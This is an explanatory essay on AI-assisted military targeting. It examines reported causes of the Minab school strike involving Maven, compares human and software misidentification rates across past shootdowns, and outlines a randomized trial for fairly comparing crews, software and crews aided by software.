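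The entry then went into Maven with other potential targets and was among the recommendations for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has since reportedly changed the software to check again for anything that would disqualify a target.

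Several people could have stopped the strike. The analysts could have corrected the main database, and those who approved the target could have asked for a recent picture. A specialist in preventing civilian harm might have noticed the school, but none reviewed the site. No rule required a review, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time for these steps.

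According to Bloomberg's sources, investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and old pictures. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting doesn't establish that AI chose to attack the school, and that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had said humans kept the final authority. In March, officials were still examining whether AI models were to blame, according to The New York Times (2026). The newspaper added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

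CNN's sources described a different failure. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays their account that the platform for developing targets contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". If so, people at that point trusted software too little. Both accounts may be true, because staff could have skipped a warning in one program while counting on another to catch mistakes. But the two failures would suggest different remedies, and the unpublished report is the obvious place to find out which matters more.

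*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike. But a Tomahawk flying to a location that people have given it is the simplest case in the earlier comparison of weapons. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missiles apparently went where people had sent them.

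The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said that the failure to update the database and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, takes the more moderate view that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

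### Why nobody can compare the error rates yet

Four shootdowns are too few to show whether people or machines misidentify targets more often. The Vincennes crew misread correct data, the F-15 pilots misjudged what they saw, and Patriot's software misclassified two aircraft. The conditions also had little in common. A crew with a minute to stop an apparent missile faces a different problem from staff who have days to check a building.

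The error rate also depends on the denominator. In 2003, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. Allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the same two mistakes come to about one in 20,000 sorties. The first rate is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a Patriot that is about to fire, and the second to a pilot deciding whether to fly.

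Correct refusals are mostly missing from the record. We know about Carlson's judgement aboard the Sides only because another ship fired. If Rogers had held fire too, Iran Air 655 would have landed in Dubai and nobody would have opened an inquiry. Pilots may turn back from doubtful targets every day without anyone counting these decisions. When software scores an object just below the threshold, that also goes uncounted unless engineers save the result.

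Most of the tests that might fill the gap are secret. The reported accuracy figures for Maven and for human analysts are the nearest thing to a public comparison, but each is a single percentage that doesn't separate false alarms from missed targets. They also measure the labelling of objects in pictures, not decisions about whether to attack.

### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair trial would give people and software the same cases with the same information. The organisers would record real sensor data over a test range where they know what every object is, including anything under a roof. Some scenes would contain lawful targets, many more lorries, farmers, friendly vehicles and decoys, and some a launcher with civilians nearby. Neither the crews nor the software's engineers should see the scenes beforehand.

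The organisers would then assign scenes at random to three groups:

- crews with the usual sensors and no recognition software
- software alone
- crews with the software's recommendations.

The last group is needed because automation bias could make a crew with software perform worse than either would alone. The organisers should insert a confident but wrong software recommendation into some of this group's scenes and see how often the crew catches it. All three groups would face the same time limits and could attack, hold fire or ask for another look. Some scenes should also change late in the same way for every group, such as a bus arriving before weapon release, to test aborting as well as recognition.

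Scoring has to cover wrong attacks, missed targets, correct refusals and the number of people each wrong attack would have killed. The organisers should publish the weights they give to these before the trial starts, since a group that never fires would otherwise win on civilian safety. They should also report results separately for each condition, because software that beats crews over open ground but loses to them in woodland might have a better average and still be a poor choice for woodland.

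The trial would have to be large. Suppose crews wrongly attack in 2% of the scenes where nobody should fire, and software does so in 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need about 2,300 such scenes in each group. The real number would be higher, because one crew's judgements of different scenes aren't fully independent. A smaller test can easily mislead. Software with a 1% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 scenes.

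Even this trial wouldn't reproduce the fear that the Vincennes crew felt, or include enemies who study the software for months. Scenes that require a judgment about proportionality would also need a different scoring method, since they have no agreed right answer. A panel of officers and lawyers could judge each choice without knowing whether a person or a program had made it, and the organisers could report how often the panel disagreed.

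Armies already have the ranges, crews and simulators for most of this. Publishing the results would be harder, because an enemy could learn from them where the software fails. An outside body could hold the scenes and release only error rates for broad conditions, which would reveal less. Meanwhile, air forces could record every time a crew or a program evaluated a possible target and did not fire, and later check a random sample against what was really there.
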